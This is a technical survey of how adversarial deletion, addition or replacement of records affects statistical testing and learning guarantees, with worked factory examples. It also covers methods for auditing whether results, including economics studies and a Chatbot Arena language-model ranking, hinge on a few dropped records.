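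### Two testing problems

How much extra data an adaptive adversary costs depends on the task. Canonne, Hopkins and colleagues (2023), in *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing*, found a gap in a standard problem where the adversary adds false records. Each record consists of k measurements with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1. The learner has to decide whether the true averages are all zero or form a vector of length at least α. An adversary controls a share η of the records, with η somewhat smaller than α. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of records she needs is

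- against an adaptive adversary, the larger of √k/α² and kη²/α⁴;
- against an oblivious one, the largest of √k/α², kη³/α⁴ and a third term, which is itself the smaller of k^(2/3)η^(2/3)/α^(8/3) and kη/α².

If k is large enough, kη³/α⁴ is the largest term in the oblivious sample requirement, and the adaptive requirement is larger by a factor of 1/η. An adaptive adversary that controls 1% of the records then forces the learner to collect about a hundred times as many records as an oblivious one would.

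The natural test adds up all the records as vectors and checks whether the sum is unusually long. Noise makes the sum of the honest records point in an unpredictable direction. An oblivious adversary must choose its records before it knows that direction, and in a space of many dimensions two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so its records barely change the length of the honest sum. An adaptive adversary sees where the honest sum points, so it can choose records that point the same way to lengthen the sum, or the opposite way to shorten it.

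Canonne and colleagues show that the adaptive adversary can create this gap in sample size just by adding records, and their oblivious adversary removes honest records only at random, so their result is not about deletion. The gap disappears if the learner wants to estimate the averages rather than test them, since that takes on the order of k/α² records against either adversary. They give evidence that it also disappears for fast algorithms, because none seems able to exploit the oblivious adversary's ignorance of the sample. In classification they consider a gap in sample size unlikely, because empirical risk minimisation works even against an adversary that can replace records at will.

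Keeping the data secret could be a partial defence, since an adversary that can't see the data has to act obliviously. Blanc and Valiant's theorem limits this benefit, because with enough extra data, polynomial in the original amount, a learner can do about as well against an adversary that has seen the whole sample.

For a test between two fully specified distributions, adaptivity matters even less. Suppose the buyer knows that the fault rate is either 10% or 20%, and the supplier may delete 5% of 1,000 records. Deletions can make a 10% rate look like 10.5%, and a 20% rate look like 15.8%. If the buyer sets her threshold at 13%, an oblivious supplier will mislead her at most about 1% of the time and an adaptive one at most about 2%. Each record shows only "fault" or "sound", so an adaptive supplier learns little from the file beyond the total number of faults.

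Vallinayagam and colleagues prove a general version that includes deletion. The sample size needed against an adaptive selector with a 5% budget lies between the sizes needed against oblivious selectors with, for example, 4.5% and 5.5%, up to constant factors. The margin can be arbitrarily small, but the constants depend on it. Seeing the sample therefore helps a selector no more than a slightly larger budget would. However, they also construct pairs of distributions, with only three possible outcomes, for which a tiny increase in the budget multiplies the required sample size by a factor that grows as a power of that size.

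### Correct records that do harm

Larsen and colleagues study an adversary that reads n random records and then adds more, all correctly labelled. This adversary can do harm without deleting or falsifying anything. The learner receives all the records in random order and still has to predict new cases from the original distribution.

The additions destroy *exchangeability*. A collection of records is exchangeable if every reordering of it is equally probable. When nobody has edited the file, its n records and the next part to arrive are n + 1 draws from one distribution, and each was equally likely to come last. A learner can then estimate her error on the new part by leaving out each of the n + 1 in turn and counting how often she gets it wrong after learning from the others.

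The *one-inclusion graph algorithm* relies on this. It lists every way that rules in the class could label the n records and the new part together, and links two labellings if they differ on exactly one item. If the known labels leave both answers open for the new part, the two possible labellings are linked, and the algorithm has to choose one. It makes the choices for all links in advance, keeping the largest number of errors under any one labelling as small as possible. For a class of VC dimension d, that number is at most d, so at most d of the n + 1 possible leave-one-out predictions are wrong under the true labelling. Since the new part is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 items, the average error is at most d/(n + 1).

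Larsen and colleagues' counterexample can be pictured as a factory with 2,000 machines, each equally likely to have made a given part. Each machine also once made a prototype, and prototypes never reach the buyer. The buyer considers the rule "nothing is faulty", which is true, and for each machine the rule "only this machine's products are faulty". This class of rules has a VC dimension of 1. The inspector draws 1,000 random parts, all sound, and about 61% of the machines made none of them.

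When nothing is added to the file, the algorithm's error is about 0.1%. Roughly 600 machines have exactly one part in the file, and each of those parts creates a link between "nothing is faulty" and "only this part is faulty". A new part from an unseen machine adds one more link. On each link the algorithm bets on one of the two possibilities, and it may bet against "nothing is faulty" on at most one link, so it has to bet on "nothing is faulty" nearly every time.

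The adversary now adds a record of the sound prototype from every machine in the file. A rule that blames one of those machines would label both its part and its prototype faulty, so it differs from "nothing is faulty" on at least two items, and the link between them disappears. Only the link for the new part remains. Whichever way the algorithm bets, it loses one bet under one labelling, so it has no reason to prefer either bet. If it chooses at random among equally good plans, it is wrong half the time on parts from unseen machines. Its error rises to about 30% here, even though the file contains more true information than before. The general theorem guarantees an error of at least one quarter, however large n is.

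Empirical risk minimisation still has error of order d log(n/d)/n, because all the random records are still in the file. In the factory, every rule that fits the file is wrong about at most one machine in 2,000. This guarantee comes from uniform convergence over the random records, and it doesn't require the new part to be interchangeable with everything in the file.

Methods that take a majority vote among consistent rules fitted to parts of the file lie in between. Their proofs assume that the parts are independent, so the rules rarely make the same mistake. An adversary that has read the file can add copies of one record that steers all the fitted rules towards the same mistake on cases the random sample missed. For the best-known voting methods, a constant number of copies is enough. The damage is limited to a logarithmic factor because each fitted rule still has the guarantee for consistent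 rules.

If the adversary must choose its additions before the inspector draws the sample, the graph algorithm's error remains at most d/(n + 1). The additions then do not depend on the random records, which remain exchangeable with the new part. Larsen and colleagues left open whether any method can reach an error of order d/n against adaptive additions.

### What carries over to deletion

A selector can produce the same failure in Larsen and colleagues' example by deleting records, without any prototypes, although they prove nothing about deletion. Suppose the inspector draws 6,000 parts from the 2,000 machines. About 300 machines appear exactly once. If the selector deletes those 300 records, or 5% of the file, every remaining machine has at least two parts in the file. A rule that labels one of these machines faulty then differs from "nothing is faulty" on two or more items, and all the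 links disappear except the one for the new part. About 20% of new parts come from machines now missing from the file, and the algorithm tosses a coin for each of them, so its error rises from about 0.02% to about 10%.

To do this, the selector must see the file to know which machines appear only once. An oblivious selector could delete all the records of some machines, but it could not pick out the remaining machines that appear only once and remove their records.

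Every rule that fits the kept file is again wrong about at most one machine in 2,000, because even the wrong rules in this class are nearly right. Empirical risk minimisation therefore has low error in this example too. With other classes it can fail, because a selector can delete exactly the records that would have ruled out a bad rule.

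## What a learner can still guarantee after deletions

Each deletion can hide only one of a rule's errors, so a supplier who may withhold 50 of 1,000 records can hide at most 50 errors. This gives the buyer a guarantee for predictions much like the one for frequencies. She may have no such guarantee if she wants to learn an entire distribution, because for some classes of distributions, deleting one record in a thousand can cause an error a hundred times the fraction deleted.

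### When some rule is always right

In the realizable case, one rule in the buyer's class makes no errors. Suppose she picks any rule that fits every record in the kept sample. On the complete sample, that rule can be wrong only about the deleted records, so its sample error there is at most η. If every sample error in the complete sample is within ε of the true error, her rule's true error is at most

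η + ε.

As with frequencies, the guarantee covers adaptive selectors. The buyer needs to know η to state the guarantee, but not to pick the rule.

With 1,000 candidate rules and 1,000 records, none deleted, a learner can be more than 95% confident that every rule consistent with the records errs on less than 1% of new parts. If up to 50 records are missing, that bound rises to 8.3%. With a million records, of which up to 5% are missing, it is 5.1%, and more data cannot bring it below 5%.

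### How much any learner must lose

Suppose two rules disagree only about a group of parts that makes up just under a fraction η of production, and the selector deletes every record from that group. The file is then the same whichever rule is true, so the learner must give the same answer in both cases. Whatever she predicts for a part in the group is wrong under one of the two rules. Her errors under the two rules therefore add up to the whole group, so under at least one rule she is wrong on at least half of it.

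Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Lower Bounds for Adversarially Robust PAC Learning*, use this argument with an attacker that only removes correctly labelled records. ("PAC", short for "probably approximately correct", is the usual name for guarantees with a tolerance and a failure probability.) They also show that suitable pairs of rules are easy to find. For example, suppose each part has many independent yes-or-no attributes, each present half the time. One rule calls a part faulty if it has four particular attributes, and another also requires a fifth. The rules disagree about one part in 32, or 3.1%, which is within a 5% budget. If the rules instead divide the data with a plane through the origin, a pair can be chosen to disagree on any fraction of the data, at least for standard distributions such as the normal.

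Their attacker can also alter new cases slightly. In many high-dimensional spaces, almost every case lies close to any region that isn't extremely improbable. By deleting a tiny fraction of the records, the attacker can create a small region where the learner is wrong and then nudge nearly all new cases into it. The supplier has no influence over new parts, so the damage it does stays at the size of the deletion.

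Suppose oven temperatures are rescaled and spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a part is faulty exactly when its temperature is above 0.5. In a complete sample of 1,000 records, the hottest non-faulty part and the coolest faulty one are about 0.002 apart, so any cut-off between them misclassifies at most about 0.2% of new parts.

The supplier now deletes the 50 faulty parts just above 0.5, so the coolest faulty part left in the file is at about 0.55. Every cut-off between 0.5 and 0.55 fits the file. The buyer misclassifies about 5% of new parts if she chooses the highest and about 2.5% if she chooses the middle. She can't do better than the middle, because if the true cut-off had been 0.55, a supplier could have produced the same gap by deleting the 50 sound parts just below it. Any choice therefore misclassifies at least 2.5% of new parts in one of the two cases. Collecting a million records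 would not narrow the gap if the supplier could still delete 5% of them. But deleting 50 parts far from the cut-off would do no harm.

The middle of the gap is a safe cut-off only because the temperatures are evenly spread. If the deleted parts all had temperatures just above 0.5, with nothing between them and 0.55, a cut-off of 0.525 would be wrong about every one of them. A trustworthy list of all 1,000 temperatures would solve this problem, even without the inspection results. The learner could use it to find the parts in the gap that are missing from the file, of which there are at most 50, and place the cut-off with half of them on each side. That cut-off would make at most 25 errors on the complete sample.

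### Between half of η and all of it

The general argument places the best guarantee between η/2 and η. Where it falls in that range depends on whether the learner can hedge.

Suppose one machine makes 5% of all parts, and these are either all faulty or all sound. The supplier deletes every record from that machine. A buyer who gives the same answer for all of that machine's parts risks being wrong about the full 5%. If she uses a *randomised rule*, tossing a coin for each new part from that machine, she misjudges 2.5% of all parts on average, whether the machine's parts are faulty or sound.

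She can hedge this way only if she knows where the gap is. Suppose instead that the catalogue lists a million machines and at most one is bad. The bad machine makes 5% of all parts, all faulty, and the rest of production is spread evenly over the catalogue. After the supplier deletes the 50 faulty records, the buyer has 950 records of sound parts, nearly all from different machines. If she predicts "sound" for every machine she hasn't seen, she errs on 5% of new parts. If she tosses a coin for each of them, she catches half the faulty parts but wrongly rejects almost half the sound ones. Predicting "sound" is her best option, so even a randomised rule can't bring her error below 5%. Production figures for each machine would help, because she could see that one machine makes 5% of the parts but appears in no record.

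A learner who doesn't know how common different kinds of cases are can therefore guarantee a loss of at most η, apart from sampling error, and she can't guarantee a smaller one.

### When every rule makes some errors

Deletions cost no more when no rule is perfect. Let the buyer choose the rule with the fewest errors on the kept sample.

1. Her rule makes no more errors on the kept records than the best rule does there.
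2. The best rule makes no more errors on the kept records than on the complete sample, which contains them.
3. Her rule may also be wrong about all ηn deleted records.

On the complete sample, her rule therefore makes at most ηn more errors than the best rule. Sampling error can add up to ε for each of the two rules, so her rule's true error is at most the best rule's true error plus η + 2ε.

On the complete inspection sample, the rule "hot parts are faulty" made 70 errors. By deleting 50 records, a supplier can get the buyer to choose a rule that makes at most 120 errors on that sample. The buyer actually chose "no part is faulty", which made 100.

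A fixed rule sometimes cannot avoid the full loss of η. Suppose the buyer knows nothing about individual parts, so she must predict "faulty" for all of them or "sound" for all. One factory makes 52.5% faulty parts and another 47.5%. Each supplier starts with 1,000 records and deletes 50 that show the more common result, which leaves 475 faulty and 475 sound parts in both files. Because the files match, a fixed rule makes the same prediction for both factories, and in one of them its error rate is five percentage points higher than that of the alternative.

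### Adversaries that also replace records

Learning theorists have mostly studied adversaries that can replace genuine records with false ones. Leslie Valiant described *malicious noise* in 1985, a year after he proposed the PAC model. The adversary may replace a randomly selected fraction η of the records with anything, including cases that never occur and false labels, but it can't choose which genuine records disappear.

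In *PAC learning with nasty noise*, Bshouty, Eiron and Kushilevitz (2002) let the adversary read the whole sample, remove records of its choice and replace them with the same number of arbitrary records. The number it may replace varies from sample to sample and averages ηn. A selector that only deletes records is a nasty adversary that adds nothing. In *Sample-Optimal PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Malicious Noise*, Shen (2021) attributes the extra power of nasty noise to the ability to erase genuine records, because this changes the distribution of the genuine records that remain.

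The table shows the lowest error a learner can guarantee in the realizable case at a 5% budget when it has plenty of data but doesn't know how common different cases are. The figures apply to classes rich enough for the adversary's constructions.

| What the adversary may do | Fixed rule | Randomised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Delete records of its choice | 5% | 5% |
| Replace records picked by chance (malicious noise) | 5.3% | 2.6% |
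| Replace records of its choice (nasty noise) | 10% | 7.5% |

In general, under malicious noise at rate η, a fixed rule can guarantee an error of η/(1 − η), and a randomised rule can guarantee half that. Under nasty noise, the corresponding errors are 2η and 3η/2. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proved the two results for randomised rules with sample sizes that grow in proportion to the VC dimension. With samples of that size, the best earlier methods for malicious noise had only reduced the error to 6/7 of a fixed rule's. The new method needs only a random mixture of majority votes, each among at most seven rules from the class.

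Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues (2026) explain in *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* why empirical risk minimisation can lose 2η to a nasty adversary. If the adversary replaces 50 genuine records with false ones, the true rule disagrees with at most 50 records in the file. The chosen rule has the fewest disagreements, so it also disagrees with at most 50, and these may all be genuine records. It may also be wrong about the 50 genuine records the adversary removed, for a total of 100 errors. If the adversary only deletes records, the true rule fits the whole file, so the chosen rule does too and can be wrong only about the removed records.

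Blanc's worst case for a randomised rule separates the two sources of error in a similar way. Two machines each make 5% of all parts. The adversary replaces the first machine's records with a few false ones, so that it looks like any of a large number of minor machines. For the second machine, the adversary adds enough false records to make the results half faulty and half sound. The buyer is wrong about every part from the first machine and, because she can only toss a coin, about half the parts from the second, so her total error is 7.5%.

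When the rule is fixed, an adversary gains most from a single kind of case that appears many times in the data. Blanc considers this obstacle unrealistic, since a learner could memorise the results for such cases, and he shows that without them, randomised rules can be converted into fixed ones with similar error. Memorising does not help against a selector that has deleted all the results for that kind of case.

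A trustworthy sample of unlabelled cases reduces the best error guarantee against nasty noise to η. Blanc's method uses the sample to estimate, for each candidate rule, how much tampering the adversary would have needed to produce the file if that rule were true. The learner then looks for a randomised rule whose error, if any given candidate were true, would be at most the tampering that candidate requires plus a small tolerance. Blanc proved that such a rule always exists. The true rule requires tampering with at most a fraction η of the records, so the error is at most about η, even though the learner never finds out which candidate is true. Klivans and colleagues showed how to find such a randomised rule in reasonable time, given a procedure for empirical risk minimisation. If the adversary can only delete records, any rule that fits the kept records already guarantees η, so the learner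 needs none of this to achieve it.

### What the power to remove records adds

In the table, each nasty-noise figure equals 5% plus 95% of the malicious-noise figure above it. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, explain the pattern. If an efficient method learns a class under malicious noise with error τ, whatever the distribution of cases, then another efficient method learns it under nasty noise with error of about

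τ(1 − η) + η.

Suppose the adversary removes records of hot parts. The remaining genuine records still have correct labels, and they look like draws from a factory that makes fewer hot parts. A method that works for every distribution therefore works for that factory too. The rule it produces may be wrong about the removed parts, which adds at most η to its error. Blanc's lower bound shows that this extra η is unavoidable in general, even with randomised rules.

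Without limits on computing time, learners can keep the error proportional to the noise rate η under both malicious and nasty noise exactly when the class has finite VC dimension. Blanc, Huang and their co-authors show that the two kinds of noise can differ greatly for fast methods designed for one known distribution, assuming that one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse, on which most cryptography relies). They construct a class that a fast method can learn accurately with malicious noise at some rate η, but for which no fast method reaches even 51% accuracy with nasty noise at rate η/100. Similar constructions work for any factor in place of 100.

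In this construction, the labels of some cases spell out a coded key made up mostly of 0s. The key determines all the other labels, which look random to anyone without it. A nasty adversary replaces the few 1s with 0s, after which every key looks the same. A malicious adversary can't remove the genuine 1s. It can add records that contradict them, but the learner can then see which digits are unreliable, and the code can tolerate many of those. If an adversary deleted the 1s without replacing them, the learner could also tell from the gaps which digits to distrust.

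The gap between malicious and nasty noise is much smaller for methods whose output doesn't change when two contradictory records of the same case, one "faulty" and one "sound", are added. If a fast method of this type tolerates malicious noise at rate η, the class is also learnable in reasonable time with nasty noise at any rate below η/2. For such a method, adding a contradictory copy of a genuine record has the same effect as deleting the record. A malicious adversary can therefore imitate one replacement with two additions, one to cancel the old record and one to insert the new. Shen's result also suggests that large gaps are unusual in practice. For rules that divide data with a plane through the origin, and a broad family of bell-shaped and similar distributions, one fast algorithm tolerates either kind of noise at a rate proportional to the target error, provided that under nasty noise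 it is allowed to collect its data in several rounds.

### Learning the distribution itself

A buyer may want to learn the whole distribution of records rather than predict one label. She starts with a class of candidate distributions that contains the true one, and measures her error in total variation distance. A class is *learnable* if, for any tolerance and failure probability, some finite number of records sampled without deletions is enough to learn every distribution in it to within that tolerance. It is *robustly* learnable against deletion if, with enough records, she can get her error down to a fixed multiple of the deletion budget plus any small tolerance.

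For yes-or-no prediction rules, a class that is learnable from unaltered data is also learnable after deletions, with a multiple of 1. In *Distribution Learnability and Robustness*, Ben-David, Bie and colleagues (2024) proved that the same is not true for classes of distributions by constructing a learnable class for which no multiple is large enough.

Each record in their example is a code. One distribution in the class might look like this:

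- 90% of records show the code 0, which is common to all the distributions.
- 9.9% show codes spread evenly over a finite list.
- 0.1% show an identifying code that belongs to this distribution and no other.

A learner with honest data needs only a simple method. If she sees an identifying code, she knows the whole distribution exactly, including codes on the list that she has never seen. If she sees none, she answers "always 0". In the example, 3,000 records contain the identifying code with 95% probability.

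The method works for every member of the class because the frequency of the list determines the frequency of the identifying code. If codes other than 0 make up at most a fraction ε of the records, "always 0" is within ε of the truth. If they make up more, the identifying code has a certain minimum frequency, so a large enough sample will probably include it. Codes other than 0 have total probability 1/j, and the identifying code has probability 1/g(j), where j is a whole number and g is a fixed function that grows faster than j. About g(1/ε) × log(1/δ) records are then enough for tolerance ε and failure probability δ.

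A selector deletes the identifying records, which are about three of the 3,000. Suppose the list contains a million codes from a catalogue of a billion. The file still holds about 300 codes from the list, probably all different, but the learner can infer almost nothing about the rest of the list from them. She can do little better than "always 0", which is wrong 10% of the time. Deleting 0.1% of the records has therefore reduced her accuracy by about ten percentage points, a hundred times the fraction deleted. She could eventually reconstruct this list from a much larger file, but for every file size the class includes lists too long to reconstruct. For members whose listed codes appear less often, the identifying code becomes rarer even faster, so the ratio of lost accuracy to the fraction deleted has no upper limit.

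Additions that an adversary fixes before the draw do not have this effect. Ben-David and colleagues show that every learnable class remains learnable under such additions, with an error of at most twice the share of added records plus a small tolerance. The learner runs her ordinary method on every sufficiently large subset of the file, at least one of which contains only genuine records, and selects the candidate that best fits the data. This takes far too long to be practical, but it proves that the file still contains enough information to learn from. After a deletion, no subset contains the missing identifying code. Deletion is in this sense the hardest part of the problem, and the same paper proves that a class robust to deletion is also robust to deletions and additions together, with a larger multiple in the error bound.

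### The four cases

Lechner and colleagues took the same class and asked what happens if the adversary sees the sample first. Their results complete the answer to whether every learnable class of distributions remains learnable:

| | Adversary deletes records | Adversary adds records |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | No | Yes |
| Adaptive | No | No |

The answer for adaptive deletion follows from the oblivious case, but there is also a single selector that defeats every learner without knowing the true distribution. It deletes identifying codes first, then uses any leftover deletions on randomly chosen records so that the learner can't infer anything from the number of missing records.

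The proof that no learner can succeed compares two distributions, one with a very long list and one whose much shorter list is a random part of the long one. Without the identifying codes, and as long as no list code appears twice, the files drawn from them look alike. But the distributions are far apart, so no single answer can be close to both.

An adaptive adversary can create the same confusion by adding records. If the true list is the long one, the adversary adds the identifying code of some short list, and if the true list is short, it adds the code of the long one. The learner then sees two identifying codes and can't tell which is genuine. A false code for a short list is plausible only if that list includes every list code in the file, so the adversary has to read the file before choosing the false code. Blanc and Valiant's subsampling theorem doesn't rule this out, because for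 additions it requires a sample that grows with the number of possible records, which is unlimited here.

Lechner and colleagues rightly call this a "somewhat contrived problem", because few real processes occasionally produce a record that reveals everything else about them, and none has an unlimited supply of codes. The example shows that not every learnable class remains learnable after deletions, but it gives no reason to expect that familiar classes would stop being learnable.

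The condition that gave the learner a guarantee in total variation distance from unaltered data also gives one after deletions. It requires that the sets where one member of the class has a higher density than another have finite VC dimension. On each of these sets, the true probability is within η + ε of the frequency in the kept data. The member of the class that best matches these frequencies is therefore also within η + ε of them, and so at most 2η + 2ε from the true distribution in total variation distance. The identifying-code class fails this condition because its lists can pick out any finite set of codes.

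### Choosing a method

The right method depends on what the learner wants and can assume. In the table, ε is the sampling error of a complete sample of the same size.

| Goal | Method | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Predict, when some rule is always right | Any rule that fits every kept record | Error at most η + ε |
| Predict, when no rule is always right | The rule with the fewest errors on the kept sample | At most η + 2ε worse than the best rule |
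| Predict, when some rule is always right but somebody may also have replaced records | The same, or a randomised rule | About 2η, or 3η/2 |
| Estimate a distribution from a family that meets the VC condition | The member that best matches the kept frequencies | Distance at most 2η + 2ε |
| Estimate a distribution from a richer class | Ask a limited set of questions instead | Each frequency within η + ε |

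These guarantees assume nothing about which records are missing. If the learner can rule out some possibilities, the rule with the fewest errors on the kept sample may no longer be the safest choice. In the supplier's file, 50 records are missing, and on the kept records "no part is faulty" makes 50 errors and "hot parts are faulty" makes 70. If the missing records could be anything, the first rule is safer, because on the complete sample it makes at most 30 more errors than the second, while the second could make as many as 70 more than the first.

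But suppose the buyer is sure the supplier withheld only faults. The first rule is then wrong about all 50 missing records and makes exactly 100 errors. The second is wrong about a missing record only if the part was cool, so it makes between 70 and 120. The first could make up to 30 more errors than the second, while the second could make at most 20 more than the first, so she should now prefer the second rule, even though it makes more errors on the records in the file.

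## Checking whether a result depends on a few records

The guarantees for learning after deletions have to cover the worst file a selector could produce. The buyer can also check whether her conclusion would survive further deletions from the particular file she has, by looking for the smallest set of records whose removal would reverse it. If removing two records out of 1,000 is enough, the conclusion rests on very little evidence, much less than if she had to remove 300.

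Suppose the supplier offers a new type of seal and sends test records for 20 parts. Each record gives the number of months before the part leaked.

| Seal | Months before the leak | Average |
|---|---|---|
| New | 20, 21, 22, 23, 24, 25, 25, 26, 44, 50 | 28 |
| Old | 22, 23, 24, 24, 25, 25, 26, 26, 27, 28 | 25 |

The new seal lasts three months longer on average. Removing the 50-month record lowers its average to 25.6 months, still above the old seal's 25, and no other single deletion narrows the gap more. Removing the 44-month record as well lowers the average to 23.25, which makes the new seal look worse than the old one. The smallest set of records whose removal reverses the result therefore has two records, a tenth of the file.

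For a comparison of two averages, this search is easy even in a large file. Freund and Hopkins (2023) prove in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression* that the best deletions are the highest values in the group with the higher average and the lowest values in the other group, so the buyer only has to decide how many to take from each. With two deletions, she has three options. Deleting two new-seal records reverses the result, deleting one of each leaves the new seal 0.2 months ahead, and deleting two old-seal records leaves it 2.4 months ahead.

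### Approximating the search

Most analyses have no such shortcut, and trying every subset is impractical. A file of 400 records has more than a billion subsets of four, so at one second per rerun, checking them all would take over 33 years.

In *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) replace the search with an approximation that they first circulated in 2020. They define the *most influential set* as the set of a given size whose removal changes the result most, and they estimate it in five steps.

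1. Run the analysis on the whole file, giving every record a weight of 1. Deleting a record means reducing its weight to 0.
2. For each record, calculate how fast the result changes as its weight starts to fall. This rate gives the record's *influence score*.
3. Sort the records by score and select those whose removal would push hardest against the conclusion, up to the number allowed.
4. Add up their scores to predict the combined effect.
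5. Delete the selected records and rerun the analysis.

In the seal example, a record's score is its distance from its group's average divided by the size of the group. The 50-month part is 22 months above average, so its score is 2.2. The 44-month part has a score of 1.6, and the highest score among the old seals is 0.3. Removing the top two records should therefore lower the new seal's lead by 3.8 months, from 3 to −0.8. Rerunning the comparison without them gives −1.75. The predicted drop is too small because it divides by the original 10 records instead of the remaining eight.

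If rerunning the analysis without the selected records reverses the conclusion, then the conclusion depends on those records, even if the approximation used to pick them was rough. If the conclusion survives, removing a different set of the same size might still reverse it.

The same steps work for *regression*, which fits a line, or its equivalent in more dimensions, to the data. A record's *residual* is its vertical distance from the line. With one explanatory variable x, measured from its average, a record's score is x times its residual, divided by the sum of x² over all records. A record therefore scores highest when its x is far from the average and it lies far from the line.

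### Why a large sample can be fragile

Broderick and colleagues show that, according to the approximation, deletions can reverse a result when

signal ÷ noise ≤ shape.

The *signal* is how far the estimate must move to change the conclusion. The *noise* is the estimate's standard error multiplied by √n, which approaches a fixed value as the sample grows. The *shape* depends mainly on the share of records deleted. When 1% of records are deleted, the shape is about 0.027 if the influence scores follow a normal distribution and at most 0.10 otherwise, as with the shift in an average.

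The usual test of statistical significance instead requires the signal to exceed 1.96 times the noise divided by √n, a threshold that falls as n grows. With normally distributed scores, it drops below the 1% deletion threshold at about 5,400 records. In larger samples, an estimate can be statistically significant and still change sign when an adversary removes 1% of the data. This can happen with a correct model and no outliers, and collecting more data of the same kind does not prevent it.

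*Robustness of OLS to sample removals* (2025) contains a more reassuring theorem about ordinary least squares (OLS), the standard way to fit a regression. Under mild conditions, OLS is robust to the loss of any k records when k is far smaller than the sample size n, however many variables the regression has. The two results are compatible, since even a small change can reverse the sign of an estimate close to zero.

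### Economics studies

Broderick and colleagues applied their method to several prominent studies, including one of Oregon's 2008 lottery for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. A year after the lottery, winners reported better health than losers on all seven measures in a survey of about 23,700 people, and most of the differences were highly significant. Removing about 0.5% of the respondents, or roughly 100 people, reversed the sign of the effect on most of the measures. On one count of healthy days, removing 11 people made the effect statistically insignificant. Reversing the sign on the most robust measure required removing just over 1% of respondents.

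Another study examined Progresa, a Mexican programme that gave cash to poor households in randomly chosen villages. The original researchers found that consumption rose among the recipients and also among their better-off neighbours, who received nothing. In the last period studied, reversing the result for poor households required removing 697 households (6.6%). For the neighbours, removing 30 households (0.7%) reversed the sign, and removing three made the effect statistically insignificant. The original researchers had already excluded the neighbours with the highest consumption, so the result still depended on a few households after outliers were trimmed.

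The result that could be reversed by removing the fewest records came from a trial of microcredit (small loans to poor households) covering about 16,500 households in Mexico. Access to loans appeared to reduce business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, and removing 15 changed it to a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

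The single household is less alarming than it sounds, because the original estimate was within one standard error of zero and nobody should have relied on its sign. Broderick and colleagues also show that, in a large enough sample, deleting any fixed share of the records can make an insignificant result significant. The Oregon findings are more troubling because the usual tests gave readers good reason to trust them.

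### Two votes in a ranking of language models

In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of audit on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method, turns the votes into a score for each language model. The difference between two scores determines the estimated probability that one language model beats the other.

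In a historical file of 57,477 votes, the top model was GPT-4-0125-preview, which OpenAI released in January 2024. Removing two votes, or 0.003%, put GPT-4-1106-preview, from November 2023, in first place. Both models are outdated, but many rankings still use this method. In several data sets, including one from professional basketball, the researchers found the following sets of records whose removal changes first place.

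| Data | Records removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| Basketball games | 17 of 109,892 | 0.016% |
| Chatbot Arena, votes by a language model | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena, questions about images | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

In the two removed Chatbot Arena votes, GPT-4-1106-preview lost to much weaker models, ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets have a large influence because the Bradley–Terry model gives them a very low probability. The researchers asked GPT-5.1, a newer language model, to judge the two votes, and it rated both as untypical of what users would prefer. But the audit looks only for votes that counted against the runner-up. The file may contain equally odd votes against the leader, and removing those as well could restore the original order.

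A reversal this easy mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. Huang, Shen and colleagues found that rankings were easier to reverse when the scores were closer. They suggest that MT-bench was more robust because experts voted on 80 carefully designed questions. It also compared only six models, which may have left a wider gap between the top models.

### When the approximation misses a reversing set

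An audit may miss a set of records whose removal would reverse the result. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024) constructed simple cases of this in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*.

In one example, 1,000 records lie around a line with a slope of −1, and one more record lies a million units away along both axes. The fitted line passes almost through that distant record, so its slope is about +1. Deleting the record would lower the slope by 2, but its influence score is only about two billionths. The score divides by the spread of all the data, nearly all of which comes from the distant record, while the actual change depends on the much smaller spread of the records that remain. Many ordinary records have higher scores, so the method deletes one of those and the slope hardly moves.

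Several outliers can also hide one another's influence, a problem known as *masking*. In a second example, ten records form a distant cluster, and deleting all ten changes the slope from 0.52 to −0.99. Deleting only one changes little because the other nine keep the fitted line close to where it was. The approximation selected some records from the cluster and some from the main group, and deleting them left the slope positive.

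Similar failures occurred in real data. In measurements of gene activity in 65,539 mouse cells, deleting 172 cells reversed the relationship between two genes. The approximation did not find a set of cells whose deletion would reverse it, even when allowed to delete 656 cells.

A *greedy* method avoids many of these failures by deleting the most influential record, recalculating everything, and then choosing the next. It passed every test in the study but was slower, taking 76 seconds with 75,000 records and 50 variables, compared with 0.03 seconds for the approximation. The researchers also recommend plotting the data, which makes it easy to see a record a million units from the rest.

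### Proving that no smaller set exists

Finding a reversing set of 100 records shows that 100 deletions are enough to reverse the result, but 50 might also be enough. Freund and Hopkins found published studies that had overlooked this. Two political scientists studied how the end of racial segregation laws in the American South affected the imprisonment of Black people. Using Broderick and colleagues' software, they reported that reversing their result would require deleting at least 19% of the data. Freund and Hopkins reversed it by deleting 28 of 504 records, or less than 6%. For a study of political freedom and reported economic growth, they lowered the claimed minimum from 5% to about 3%. Even smaller reversing sets may exist in both cases.

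In *Provably Auditing Ordinary Least Squares in Low Dimensions*, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) developed methods that give upper and lower bounds on how much data must be removed before an estimated effect becomes zero. The methods allow partial deletions, such as removing half a record. Their running time grows exponentially with the number of variables. Moitra and Rohatgi also prove, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, that no exact method can avoid this growth in general.

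Moitra and Rohatgi tested the methods on house prices in 506 districts of Greater Boston. In one regression, which controlled for crime, the greedy method had to remove 90% of the districts to eliminate the effect of zoning for large plots. Moitra and Rohatgi eliminated it by removing 27%, and proved that at least 8% had to be removed. The 27% were the only districts with any large-plot zoning. They all had low crime rates and resembled suburbs, while the rest resembled the city proper. In 116 of 156 two-variable regressions, the upper and lower bounds on how much data had to be removed were within a factor of two of each other. Some results survived the removal of more than half the data.

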